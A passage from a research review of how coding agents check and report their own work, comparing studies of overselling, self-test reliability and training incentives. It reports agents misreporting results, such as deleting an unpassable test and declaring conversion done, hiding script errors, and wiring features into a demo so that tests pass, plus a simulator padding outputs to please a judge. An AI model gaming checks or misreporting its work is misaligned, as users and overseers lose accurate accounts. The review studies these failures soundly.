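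*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far lower figure from the same collection. The study comes from Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for examining AI agents. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 *SWE-chat* sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Zhang defines overselling as making work seem more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. A severe case must also be flagrant or consequential. Flagrant cases are either blatant and persistent or show evidence of malicious intent. Consequential cases do serious damage, for example by sending unreviewed code to production. In one example, an agent assigned to convert a set of tests deleted one it could not get to pass, then announced "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

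A third study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions from a broader collection that includes sessions from *SWE-chat*. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of them.

| Study | What counts | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports, each from a different session | 37.24% |
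| Tang and colleagues | A misreport that the developer objected to | 16,118 episodes of correction or objection | 22.58% |
| Zhang, public sessions | Flagrant or consequential overselling | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang, Transluce's sessions | Flagrant or consequential overselling | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |

The 22.58% is a share of complaints and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. These episodes would affect at most 18% of the sessions, even if each came from a different session. Both figures leave out false claims that developers never noticed or fixed themselves without complaining.

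Severity probably explains most of the gap between 37% and 2%. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one minor unsupported claim. For example, one agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. Few people would call that flagrant or consequential. If 37% of sessions contain some unfaithful claim and 1.8% contain severe overselling, about one in twenty unfaithful sessions is severe, which is plausible.

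The definitions also cover different things. A wrong explanation of a bug or a miscounted list of files is unfaithful, but it doesn't necessarily make the work look more finished than it is.

The sampling should have narrowed the gap, because Zhang examined whole sessions, which offer more chances to find a false claim than the single report Yang and colleagues took from each. But the studies also searched differently. Zhang used a language model as the judge and tuned its instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have made it miss some real ones. Language models can overlook many unfaithful claims. GPT-6 Astra caught 59.7% when Yang and colleagues simply asked it to find them, and 87.0% when they also gave it their categories.

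Severe overselling was much rarer in Transluce's own sessions than in the public ones. Zhang measured the same behaviour in both, so definitions cannot explain the difference, but the developers, tasks and models may all have differed. Zhang warns against comparing models with these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The rounded 0.1% represents only two to five sessions, so the exact rate is uncertain, although chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

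## How much a passing self-check tells us

A self-test can pass on wrong work, which is called a false green. How much a pass should raise confidence in the work depends on how often correct work passes and how often wrong work does. These rates are hard to measure because they require knowing whether the work was correct when the agent checked it, and most benchmarks grade only the final version, which the agent may have repaired since.

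Luo and colleagues graded the first candidate as well as the final work. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs that includes the Coq proof described earlier. One run was missing, leaving 2,669 transcripts. The harness, Terminus-2, gives the model a terminal and prompts it for an analysis, a plan and some commands at each turn. Its instructions do not tell the model to test its work, so any checks it runs are unprompted.

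### Grading the first candidate

Three language models read each transcript without seeing its grade. They looked for the earliest action that left the work complete enough to submit, even if the work was wrong or the agent later called it a draft. They then classified the first round of checks, which ends when the agent makes a repair. They labeled the round an error if any check showed a fault, a pass if at least one check passed and none showed a fault, and unresolved if, for example, every check timed out.

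A majority vote among three judges settled most labels. The strongest judge decided in the 106 transcripts where some part of the vote had no majority. On a trial set of 20 transcripts, about 87% of that judge's labels matched the human-reviewed labels.

Luo and colleagues then set up a fresh copy of each task, reran the recorded commands up to the first candidate, and ran the official grader. This worked in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts. They averaged each result over a model's three runs, and then over the ten models:

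| Question | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent check a complete candidate? | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| How often does the check give a usable result? | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| How often does the check expose an error in a wrong candidate? | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| How often does a right candidate pass? | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| When the check shows an error, how often is the candidate wrong? | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
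| When the candidate passes, how often is it right? | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| When the check exposes an error in a wrong candidate, how often is the final work right? | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

Agents almost never skipped checking, but their checks missed nearly four in ten wrong candidates, and the agents repaired only about half the errors the checks exposed.

### What a first pass is worth

A candidate that passes is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That is still an improvement, because only 31.93% of first candidates were right. The likelihood ratio measures the improvement:

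P(pass | right) = 90.25%

P(pass | wrong) ≈ 100% − 61.43% = 38.57%

likelihood ratio ≈ 90.25 / 38.57 ≈ 2.3

Before the check, the odds that a candidate is right are 31.93 to 68.07, or 0.47. Multiplying by 2.3 gives odds of about 1.1, or a probability of 52%, close to the 51.52% that Luo and colleagues observed. The 38.57% is slightly too high because it counts unresolved checks on wrong candidates as passes. Even if every unresolved check were on a wrong candidate, the ratio of 2.3 would rise only to about 2.4.

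An error is stronger evidence than a pass. Wrong candidates show an error 61.43% of the time and right candidates at most 9.75% of the time, so an error is at least 6.3 times as likely when the candidate is wrong.

The averages hide a pattern across models. In this table, the ratios come from dividing the two pass rates:

| Model | First candidates that are right | Right candidates that pass | Wrong candidates that pass | Ratio | Right after a pass |
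|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 92.6% | 30.3% | 3.1 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 87.4% | 28.5% | 3.1 | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 88.9% | 34.0% | 2.6 | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 90.5% | 37.2% | 2.4 | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 86.8% | 29.4% | 2.9 | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 2.5 | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 91.5% | 51.1% | 1.8 | 55.8% |
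| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 93.1% | 46.2% | 2.0 | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 89.8% | 42.2% | 2.1 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 91.5% | 50.4% | 1.8 | 64.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B has one of the highest ratios, but its work is the least likely to be correct when its self-check passes, because so few of its candidates were correct before the check. The four strongest models have the lowest ratios, probably because they seldom make mistakes that crash a program or leave a file missing, and their other mistakes are harder to find.

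Averaging before or after dividing makes little difference here, since the mean of the ten ratios is 2.4. The labels matter more, because an error is labeled as exposed even if the agent overlooks it, so agents probably noticed fewer errors than the 61.43% suggests.

The labels also don't distinguish a folder listing from a thorough test suite, so the 2.3 averages over strong and empty checks. An empty check passes every candidate, including the wrong ones, so at most about 39% of wrong candidates can have received only empty checks. The true share could be much lower, because careful checks miss errors too.

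### What the last pass is worth

*FeatureArc*, the benchmark in which agents extend a feature stage by stage, records the last self-test of each stage instead of the first check. Its published figures give the two pass rates after a little arithmetic, with "right" meaning that the stage passed the hidden tests of its new behaviour:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right stages | 2,630 − 1,304 | 1,326 |
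| Stages that ended on a passing self-test | 73.8% of 2,630 | about 1,941 |
| Right stages among these | 52.7% of 1,941 | about 1,023 |
| Wrong stages among these | 1,941 − 1,023 | about 918 |
| P(pass \| right) | 1,023 / 1,326 | 77.1% |
| P(pass \| wrong) | 918 / 1,304 | 70.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 77.1 / 70.4 | 1.1 |

These figures pool all the stages, whereas Luo and colleagues' averages give each model equal weight. The difference in weighting does not explain the lower ratio, because the ratios for individual agents range from 0.96 for GPT-6 Astra to 1.30 for Grok 4.7, all below the lowest ratio in the previous table. The calculation also counts about 320 stages with no clear test result as not passing. Leaving them out lowers the ratio to 1.05.

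*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gives a similar result for 55,487 submissions. The odds of success were 91.4 to 8.6 overall and 91.7 to 8.3 after a passing test run, a ratio of about 1.04. In the paper's smaller sample, the pass rates were 73% for accepted submissions and 78% for wrong ones, a ratio of 0.94, though chance could explain a difference of this size.

The last column below applies each ratio to work that someone is 60% confident in:

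| Source | Type of pass | Ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | First round of checks on the first candidate | 2.3 | 78% |
| *FeatureArc* | Last self-test of a stage | 1.1 | 62% |
| *BOBA* | Passing test run before submission | 1.04 | 61% |

By these measures, the first check is usually weak but informative, and the last test before stopping comes close to being perfunctory.

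### Repairing until the tests pass

One likely reason for the difference is that agents often keep repairing their work until their tests pass. This fixes many of the errors that those tests can catch, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the tests cannot detect. This explanation is an inference, because none of the three studies compares the first and last checks in the same runs.

A good check can lead to an uninformative final pass. Suppose an agent runs Check A on the 1,000 candidates from the first section, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. Check A passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so 60 right and 320 wrong candidates fail. The agent then revises all of these until they pass. Suppose the 60 stay right, the agent corrects 160 of the wrong ones, and it changes the other 160 just enough to pass, leaving them wrong.

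| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidates | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Passed at once | 540 | 80 | 87% |
| Passed after revision | 220 | 160 | 58% |
| All submissions | 760 | 240 | 76% |

Testing and repair raised the share of correct work from 60% to 76%. But every submission ended with a pass, so a final pass was equally likely for correct and incorrect work, a ratio of exactly 1. Knowing which submissions passed on the first try would still separate the safer group from the riskier one. Real agents sometimes stop without a pass, so their last result may be slightly informative.

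The sample from *BOBA* fits this account. Agents had seen a test fail before 77% of the wrong submissions and 62% of the accepted ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An earlier failure was therefore more informative about the work than the final pass. But harder requests could produce the same pattern, so this does not show that repair weakened the final pass as evidence.

The studies also differ in their tasks, models and labels, and any of these could contribute to the gap. Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that *FeatureArc*'s hidden tests were unfair and rejected good work. *FeatureArc* examined 60 false greens in which the agent's checks had exercised every criterion. In 46 of them, the first failed expectation was stated in the specifications or followed from them, and in the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

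The other explanation is that agents were building on their own earlier mistakes, which their tests for the latest stage seldom covered. When the previous stage had passed, 70.2% of stages were right overall, compared with 71.3% of those that ended on a passing self-test. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. A passing self-test therefore multiplied the odds that a stage was right by only 1.05 and 1.11 respectively, so it was nearly uninformative even when the earlier work was sound.

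### An experiment on revised repairs

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. For each of 449 reported problems, one system wrote a repair and another wrote a test based on the report. If the repair did not pass the test, a model revised the repair, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds.

| Model | When the generated test passed | Repairs | Failed the grader's tests |
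|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At once | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | At once | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |

In one task, Django's administration pages had to show JSON, a common text format for data, instead of a Python dictionary. The first repair failed the generated test, whose only example was `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised repair converted values to JSON and showed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. It handled the example correctly but failed the hidden test, which also included a value that JSON cannot represent and required the page to show it as text.

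Work that passes a test after revision deserves less confidence than work that passed the same test the first time. This does not necessarily mean that revision made the work worse. The revised repairs had already failed a test, so they were more likely to be wrong from the start. With Claude, revision increased the number of solved problems by five overall.

Hiding the test did not solve the problem. When Claude saw only whether the test had passed, 8 of the 14 repairs that passed after revision still failed the grader. Better tests helped much more. With the developers' own tests, Ahmed and colleagues found that only 5.8% of Claude's passing repairs and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed, because they broke something else.

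The revised groups are small and the models are old. Newer agents seem better at repair. In Luo and colleagues' data, the four strongest models ended with correct work in 68% to 76% of cases where the first check exposed an error. Of their candidates that passed the first check, 56% to 67% were correct at that point. The comparison favours the repaired work because it was graded only at the end of the run, after any further corrections. Even so, an early failure alone is not a reason to distrust a strong agent's final work.

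### How much checking and repair improve the work

Agents improve their work considerably after the first candidate, even though a pass on their last check is weak evidence that the work is correct. In Luo and colleagues' runs, average accuracy rose from 31.93% for first candidates to 57.34% for final work, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 14.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 36.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

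Most of this gain seems to come from errors that the first round of checks exposed. For each model, multiplying the share of wrong candidates by the detection rate and the repair rate gives the points gained this way. These average 18.5 points, nearly three quarters of the total gain. The rest probably comes mainly from errors that the first round missed and the agent corrected later.

The 25.4-point difference is only a rough measure of what checking contributes. No comparison group worked without checks, and an agent that expects to test its work may write a rougher first version than one that must submit immediately. The two averages also cover slightly different runs, because first-candidate accuracy excludes runs with no candidate the researchers could replay.

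Luo and colleagues also stress that models with higher repair rates had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. But their figures give the same correlation between first-candidate accuracy and final accuracy. Stronger models produce better first candidates and are also better at repair, so the correlation does not show that repair skill caused the better results. The researchers then trained smaller models in checking and repair, which is a more direct test.

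Work after the first passing self-test appears to add less. Yang, Xue and colleagues graded the patches agents had at that point and found that about 30% failed the hidden tests, so there was still room for improvement. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its first pass, and these accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. Yet in 80% to 87% of the runs, it submitted the patch it already had.

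When it did change the patch, the changes helped on balance. For every 100 changed patches, 12 more went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20 more per 100 went from right to wrong than the reverse, and submitting at the first pass would have raised its share of solved tasks by 1.7 percentage points.

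## Why training may favour checks that seldom fail

Reinforcement learning and imitation might each accidentally train agents to build weak checks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In imitation, a model learns to reproduce transcripts of good work, often from a stronger model. A simpler possible cause of weak checks is that the model doesn't know how to build better ones.

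### Rewarding only the outcome

Suppose an agent is trained on a task with an outcome reward, which is 1 if its final work passes hidden tests and 0 if it fails. A check does not change the work, so it can raise the reward only if the agent finds a fault and repairs it. Checking also takes time and tokens, and a false alarm may lead the agent to break correct work. An outcome reward therefore favours a check only if the resulting repairs outweigh the damage from false alarms and the time and tokens used.

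Let q be the probability that the candidate is wrong. If it is wrong, the check exposes the fault with probability d, and the agent then repairs it with probability r. If the candidate is right, checking leads the agent to spoil it with probability a. Running the check carries a penalty c, in the same units as the reward.

reward without the check = 1 − q

reward with the check = (1 − q)(1 − a) + q·d·r − c

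gain from the check = q·d·r − (1 − q)·a − c

The runs by Luo and colleagues suggest values of about 0.61 for d and 0.49 for r:

| Chance that the candidate is wrong | Gain from repairs, q·d·r | Extra gain if the check exposed 81% of faults | Share of right work that could be spoiled before a free check stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (average in Luo and colleagues' runs) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 64% |
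| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3% |

On tasks the model usually gets right, a strong check adds little more reward than a weak one. Raising the detection rate by 20 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, so a small loss of reward elsewhere cancels the benefit. False alarms also matter more. In Luo and colleagues' runs, up to 9.75% of correct candidates failed the first round of checks. If the agent then broke a third of those, it would lose about as much on easy tasks as it gained from repairs.

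If this argument is right, agents should run weak checks on easy tasks and aim their checks at faults they can fix. Exposing a fault brings no reward if the agent can't repair it, and a crash or a missing file is usually easier to repair than a wrong formula. Repair rates varied about threefold across models, so the same improvement in detection would increase reward about three times as much for the model best at repair as for the worst.

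An outcome reward also gives no credit for a warning. An agent that reports a fault it could not fix gets the same zero as one that declares success with the same fault in place, even though most users would much prefer the warning.

The main difficulty with this argument is that the formula also rewards strong checks on hard tasks. Developers have good reason to train on hard tasks, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves. The gains from checking and repair in Luo and colleagues' runs suggest that the rewards on hard tasks can be large. The three models they trained to check spoiled correct work in under 2% of runs, but most of the models' first candidates were wrong, so there was little correct work to spoil.

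The formula also gives an empty check a gain of −c, because it neither exposes nor spoils anything. An outcome reward can therefore explain why a model stops improving its checks, but not why it would learn to run an empty one.

### One reward for a whole run

An empty check might become a habit if it often appears in successful runs. A run can contain a hundred actions but earns a single reward. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. Training then makes every action in the above-average runs more likely and every action in the below-average runs less likely, whether or not the action affected the result.

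Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and four succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. The agent ends some of the runs by listing the folder, which changes nothing:

| | Runs with the listing | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, +0.5 each | 3 | 1 |
| Failures, −0.5 each | 1 | 3 |
| Total | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Training makes the listing more likely on this task. If the argument is right, agents should develop low-effort habits near the end of a run, such as reopening a file or printing a success message.

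Training could also teach a model to avoid tests that might fail, because failing tests are more common in unsuccessful runs. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models were reluctant to test a finished program from end to end, and preferred narrow tests that they could be confident of passing. Greenblatt suspects, with lower confidence, that they had learned to associate failing tests with poor reward. He thinks that poor judgment about testing is also part of the cause.

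Over many tasks, however, chance associations should cancel out. If four of eight runs contain the listing and it has no connection with success, at least three of the four successes will contain it 24% of the time (17 of 70 possible splits). The probability is the same for the four failures.

Even a lasting association between a check and success may have no effect on training. Suppose the agent lists the folder after 75% of the runs that went smoothly and 25% of those that ran into trouble, and only the smooth runs succeed. Successful runs without a listing also train the model to finish smooth work without one. The standard update changes the model less when it makes a choice that was already likely, so for every four smooth runs, the three listings each get a weight of 0.25 and the one omission gets a weight of 0.75. These weights balance exactly, as do those in the failed runs. On average,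 training neither strengthens nor weakens a check that has no effect on the result.

Two weaker versions of the argument remain plausible. First, because training uses a limited number of runs, a habit can become more common by chance until nearly every run contains it. Training then has few runs without the habit for comparison, so it may be slow to remove the habit even if it wastes a little time. Second, a model may learn a general tendency to verify before it learns which checks are useful. Reinforcing useful checks then makes empty checks more common too.

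Trained models show little association between writing tests and success. In the runs Chen and colleagues examined, the largest gap was for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, which wrote test files on 92.3% of the tasks it solved and 82.5% of those it failed. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them slightly more often on tasks it failed. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on failed tasks and 4.82 times on solved ones, so training on this association alone would discourage repeated testing. These figures compare different tasks, not repeated attempts at one task, and were measured after training. The association could have been stronger during training, but the figures don't support one as strong as three to one.

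### Imitating successful runs

Developers often train a smaller model on transcripts from a stronger one, which is called distillation. They usually keep only the runs whose final work passes a grader, to avoid teaching mistakes. If most checks in those runs pass, the smaller model trains mainly on examples of an agent running a check, getting a good result and stopping. With fewer examples of checks that expose a fault, it may learn to run checks without learning that their purpose is to find faults.

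The filter also treats strong and empty checks alike. It keeps a run that ends with a folder listing if the work happens to be right. If the agent finds a fault, cannot repair it and reports it honestly, the filter removes the run because the work is wrong. The student therefore never trains on a run that rightly ends in an admission of failure.

If training favours checks that seldom fail, agents should almost always check, usually report a pass and handle failures badly. Luo and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since their agents almost always checked but repaired only about half of the faults they exposed. However, weak repair skills would produce the same result.

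Successful runs also contain more repairs than the argument implies. GLM-5.2, which Luo and colleagues used as a teacher, solved 78.7% of the TerminalBench tasks, but only 44.8% of its first candidates were correct. So at least about 43% of its successful runs included the repair of a wrong first candidate. A student model trained on all of these runs would get many examples of faults being found and fixed, at least on tasks of similar difficulty.

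Luo and colleagues raise a different problem with copying whole runs. The teacher checks its own candidates, which may contain different mistakes from the student's. A strong teacher might seldom forget to create a required file, so its transcripts would seldom show how to notice that the file is missing. A weaker student that often forgets the file would then see few examples of the check it needs most. Imitation learning researchers have long known that this mismatch arises whenever a learner gets into situations its teacher avoided. The student would learn checks that suit the teacher's mistakes, even if the training data contained plenty of repairs.

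### Judges that credit confident wording

Hidden tests can't grade every task, so developers may use a language model to judge work such as a research report, a design or a long conversation. If the judge can't easily confirm that the work is right, and gives higher scores to work that sounds successful, training will favour the appearance of success over correct work. The trained model would then tend to produce success messages that appear whatever the result, overstated reports, and tests that look thorough but are easy to pass.

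Advani tested how well language models can detect false claims of success in customer-service transcripts. Five models judged whether the agent had completed its task, using five different prompts. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, even when the judge received the full task specification. Judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the transcript contained phrases that claimed success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks using the first measure, so the transcripts contained evidence that the judges failed to use.

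Advani studied judges but did not train a model with them. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team used a judge to train a model that simulates the environments in which agents work. Given a command or a click, the model predicts what the computer would return. The judge scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency.

During training, the model learned to add praise to the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful.

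In response, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked whether predictions were correct, which wording could not sway. It told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so that praise there would not add to the reward. It also removed the model's reasoning so that the judge saw only the predicted output.

The trained model was a simulator, not an agent checking its own work. The result therefore shows that training can produce unwarranted success messages, but not that training caused the ones agents write. The simulator could also affect agents indirectly, because the team uses it to train them, and an agent trained in a simulator that adds false success messages could learn to trust them.

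Yang and colleagues write that an evaluator "rewards the report rather than the work" when it credits a stated accomplishment without examining the records. They also cite a test that limits this argument, in which fixed persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with a GPT-4 judge. Work that is mostly right but includes a false claim the judge doesn't check is probably a greater danger than confident wording alone.

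### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt proposes a broader version of this argument in the Redwood Research essay, using "apparent-success-seeking" to mean a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt describes this as a collection of habits that worked during training, rather than a single deliberate goal of deceiving people, and attributes the habits mainly to the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

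Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a Python project to asynchronous code, which can handle several operations without waiting for each to finish. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they also used the old functions, so they did not check the new ones. The agent reported an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, but when asked directly, it said it had not done the conversion.

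Greenblatt suggests several explanations for why the agent kept running tests that could not detect the missing conversion. Training may have punished the model for letting tests fail, or for changing existing tests, since that can be a way of cheating. The agent may also have avoided moving the tests to the new functions because that would have revealed whether those functions worked.

The evidence is one person's experience on unusually difficult tasks, many of them research work that no program can grade. Greenblatt says that the problems are less common on ordinary software tasks. This fits the argument, but the argument does not by itself explain why weak checks are also common in benchmarks of repair tasks with hidden tests, where confident wording is not rewarded. Models may carry habits from one kind of task to another, as Greenblatt suspects, but the essay reports no experiment on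 this. Smyth and colleagues cite other research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they think graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

Rewards could also encourage code that hides errors. Suppose a program has to process 100 records and one of them is damaged. If the program stops with an error, it fails every hidden test that runs it on those records, but if it silently skips the damaged record, it fails only the tests that check for that record. An outcome reward would then favour skipping the record whenever the tests were incomplete, even if the user wanted to know about the damage. This is one way to interpret Karpathy's remark, quoted earlier, that reinforcement learning has made models afraid of exceptions.

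Greenblatt describes a related case from ordinary use. An agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. When Greenblatt later found that the machines weren't working and asked why, the agent explained that the script had failed. It had seen the error and left it out of the report. Neither Karpathy's remark nor this case connects the behaviour to a particular reward, and models could also have learned broad error handling from the human code they were trained on.

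### Working towards the tests within reach

Hidden tests cover only part of what a user wants. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to treat passing any test it can run as the goal, and give less attention to requirements that no test covers. Such a model would rely on the tests it is given and write few of its own.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied how access to a good test suite changes an agent's work. They gave agents a working table component for websites, written in React, and asked them to reproduce its behaviour as a reusable library in Angular, another web framework. The 222 tests operate the table in a browser, so they need a web page that displays it. A small demonstration program, which is supposed to use the library, provides that page. An agent can therefore pass the tests by building the behaviour into the demonstration program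 and leaving the library unused.

The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running on Claude Opus 4.7 and on GPT-5.5. Each ran three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see which ones passed, but its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it could run them without that warning. Ma and colleagues then examined four features the library should have provided: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

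| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Features missing from the library or unused, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
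| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Access to the tests led to almost perfect scores, but in seven of the twelve runs, the library lacked at least one feature or the demonstration did not use it. The exception among the GPT-5.5 runs with access scored 161; the agent never used the tests and delivered a real but incomplete library.

Ma and colleagues tested whether a library feature was unused by disabling it and rerunning the tests. One run with GPT-5.5 and one with Claude had each passed all 29 tests of column resizing. Disabling the resizing code in the GPT-5.5 library changed none of the results, because the demonstration had its own copy of the code. Disabling it in the Claude library made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The original suite therefore checked the table's behaviour very well but was only a perfunctory check of whether the library worked.

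The agents also seem to have used the supplied tests instead of writing their own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access to the suite, and none in the six runs with access. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Another delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, and reported that the table component was finished, alongside "222 passed".

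The agents without access also checked poorly. They wrote tests for individual functions but never tried the table in a browser, and their work failed between 33 and 74 of the 222 tests. One considered a browser test but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". Ma and colleagues conclude that what the agents lack is "not capability but disposition", since an agent that runs a supplied suite 114 times is plainly able to test.

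That conclusion seems too strong. Running somebody else's tests takes much less skill than deciding what to test, and the agents' final reports suggest that some of them did not notice the library was missing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that possibility. They did not vary training and leave open whether rewards from tests caused the behaviour. A single task with three runs per condition can show that the behaviour happens, but not how common it is. The warning may also have mattered, since Claude never left a library feature unused when the warning was present, although the two sets of instructions differed in other ways too.

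### When the model cannot write a better check

Writing a good test requires knowing the right answer and guessing which mistakes are likely. An agent that has misunderstood a task lacks this knowledge when it most needs a good test, so it could write weak checks even if training did not reward them. If this explains weak checks, models should also write weak tests when testing is the whole task, and they should miss mistakes in other models' work as often as in their own.

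Both predictions hold fairly well. On *TestSuiteBench*, described earlier, agents only had to write tests, and the best suite missed over 40% of the planted faults. In *REAgent* (2026), which presents a system for repairing reported software problems, models writing tests for reported bugs without further guidance produced a correct set only 12.97% of the time. A set counted as correct if it reproduced the bug, passed after the developers' fix and contained no failing regression test. The paper attributes such failures largely to "inherent constraints of current models".

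Models also have trouble judging work they did not write. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reviewers judged a correct and an incorrect implementation of the same request. They accepted the correct one and rejected the incorrect one in only 4% to 19% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. *Accepted but Wrong* found no sign that models are especially likely to miss their own errors. They probably would be if weak checks came mainly from a wish to make their own work look good.

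But agents can often produce better checks than they do. *REAgent*'s own procedure, which gives the models more guidance and several rounds of revision, raised the share of correct test sets to between 23% and 46%. Greenblatt found that an agent might present a badly flawed dataset without comment, then identify the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues.

*BOBA* gives a rough estimate of how much ability goes unused. After a failed request, agents that were not told of the failure repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests by the next request, depending on the model. After one message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. Restarting on the same code without the message did not help, so a fresh look at the work does not explain the gain. In another setting, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 received the message again after every failed repair and fixed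 54% to 59% of their mistakes within eight rounds. More than 40% remained, many of which the models may have been unable to find or fix.

The agents also learned from the message which submissions were worth searching, so the improvement does not prove that they had been careless. In the formula for outcome reward, the message raises q from about 0.09 to nearly 1, which increases the expected gain from searching more than tenfold. An agent trained on that reward would have good reason to search hard only after receiving the message.

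Being bad at finding faults can also weaken a model's incentive to check. If its checks expose only 10% of faults instead of 61%, the gain from repairs on tasks with even odds of success falls from 0.15 to about 0.02. Checking then adds almost nothing to the model's reward, so training does little to make its checks more careful. A model that starts out good at finding faults gains more reward from each check, so the same reward scheme could widen the gap between the two models.

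## What happens when training or instructions change

If imitation weakens an agent's checks, changing what the agent imitates should change how well it checks. Luo and colleagues tested this with a method in which a small model makes its own mistakes and a stronger model then checks and repairs the work.

### Training on checks of the student's own work

The stronger model, the teacher, was GLM-5.2. The students were three Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. For each training task, the method has five steps:

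1. The student works until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same transcript and files, plus a temporary instruction to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
3. The official grader tests the result, and the researchers keep the run only if it passes.
4. They delete the temporary instruction, because the student will not have it later.
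5. The student trains on the transcript but learns to imitate only the teacher's part. Its own part serves as context.

The temporary instruction warns against many of the weak checks described earlier. The teacher may use a file's existence, plausible text or a successful compilation as supporting evidence only when it cannot test the required behaviour more directly. It must not take an expected value from the program under test or repeat checks "merely to demonstrate verification".

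For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same students on the teacher's whole runs. They used only tasks on which both methods had produced a successful run, which gave each student about 7,500 examples of each kind. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Benchmark | Student | Before training | Trained on whole runs | Trained on checks and repairs |
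|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 35B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

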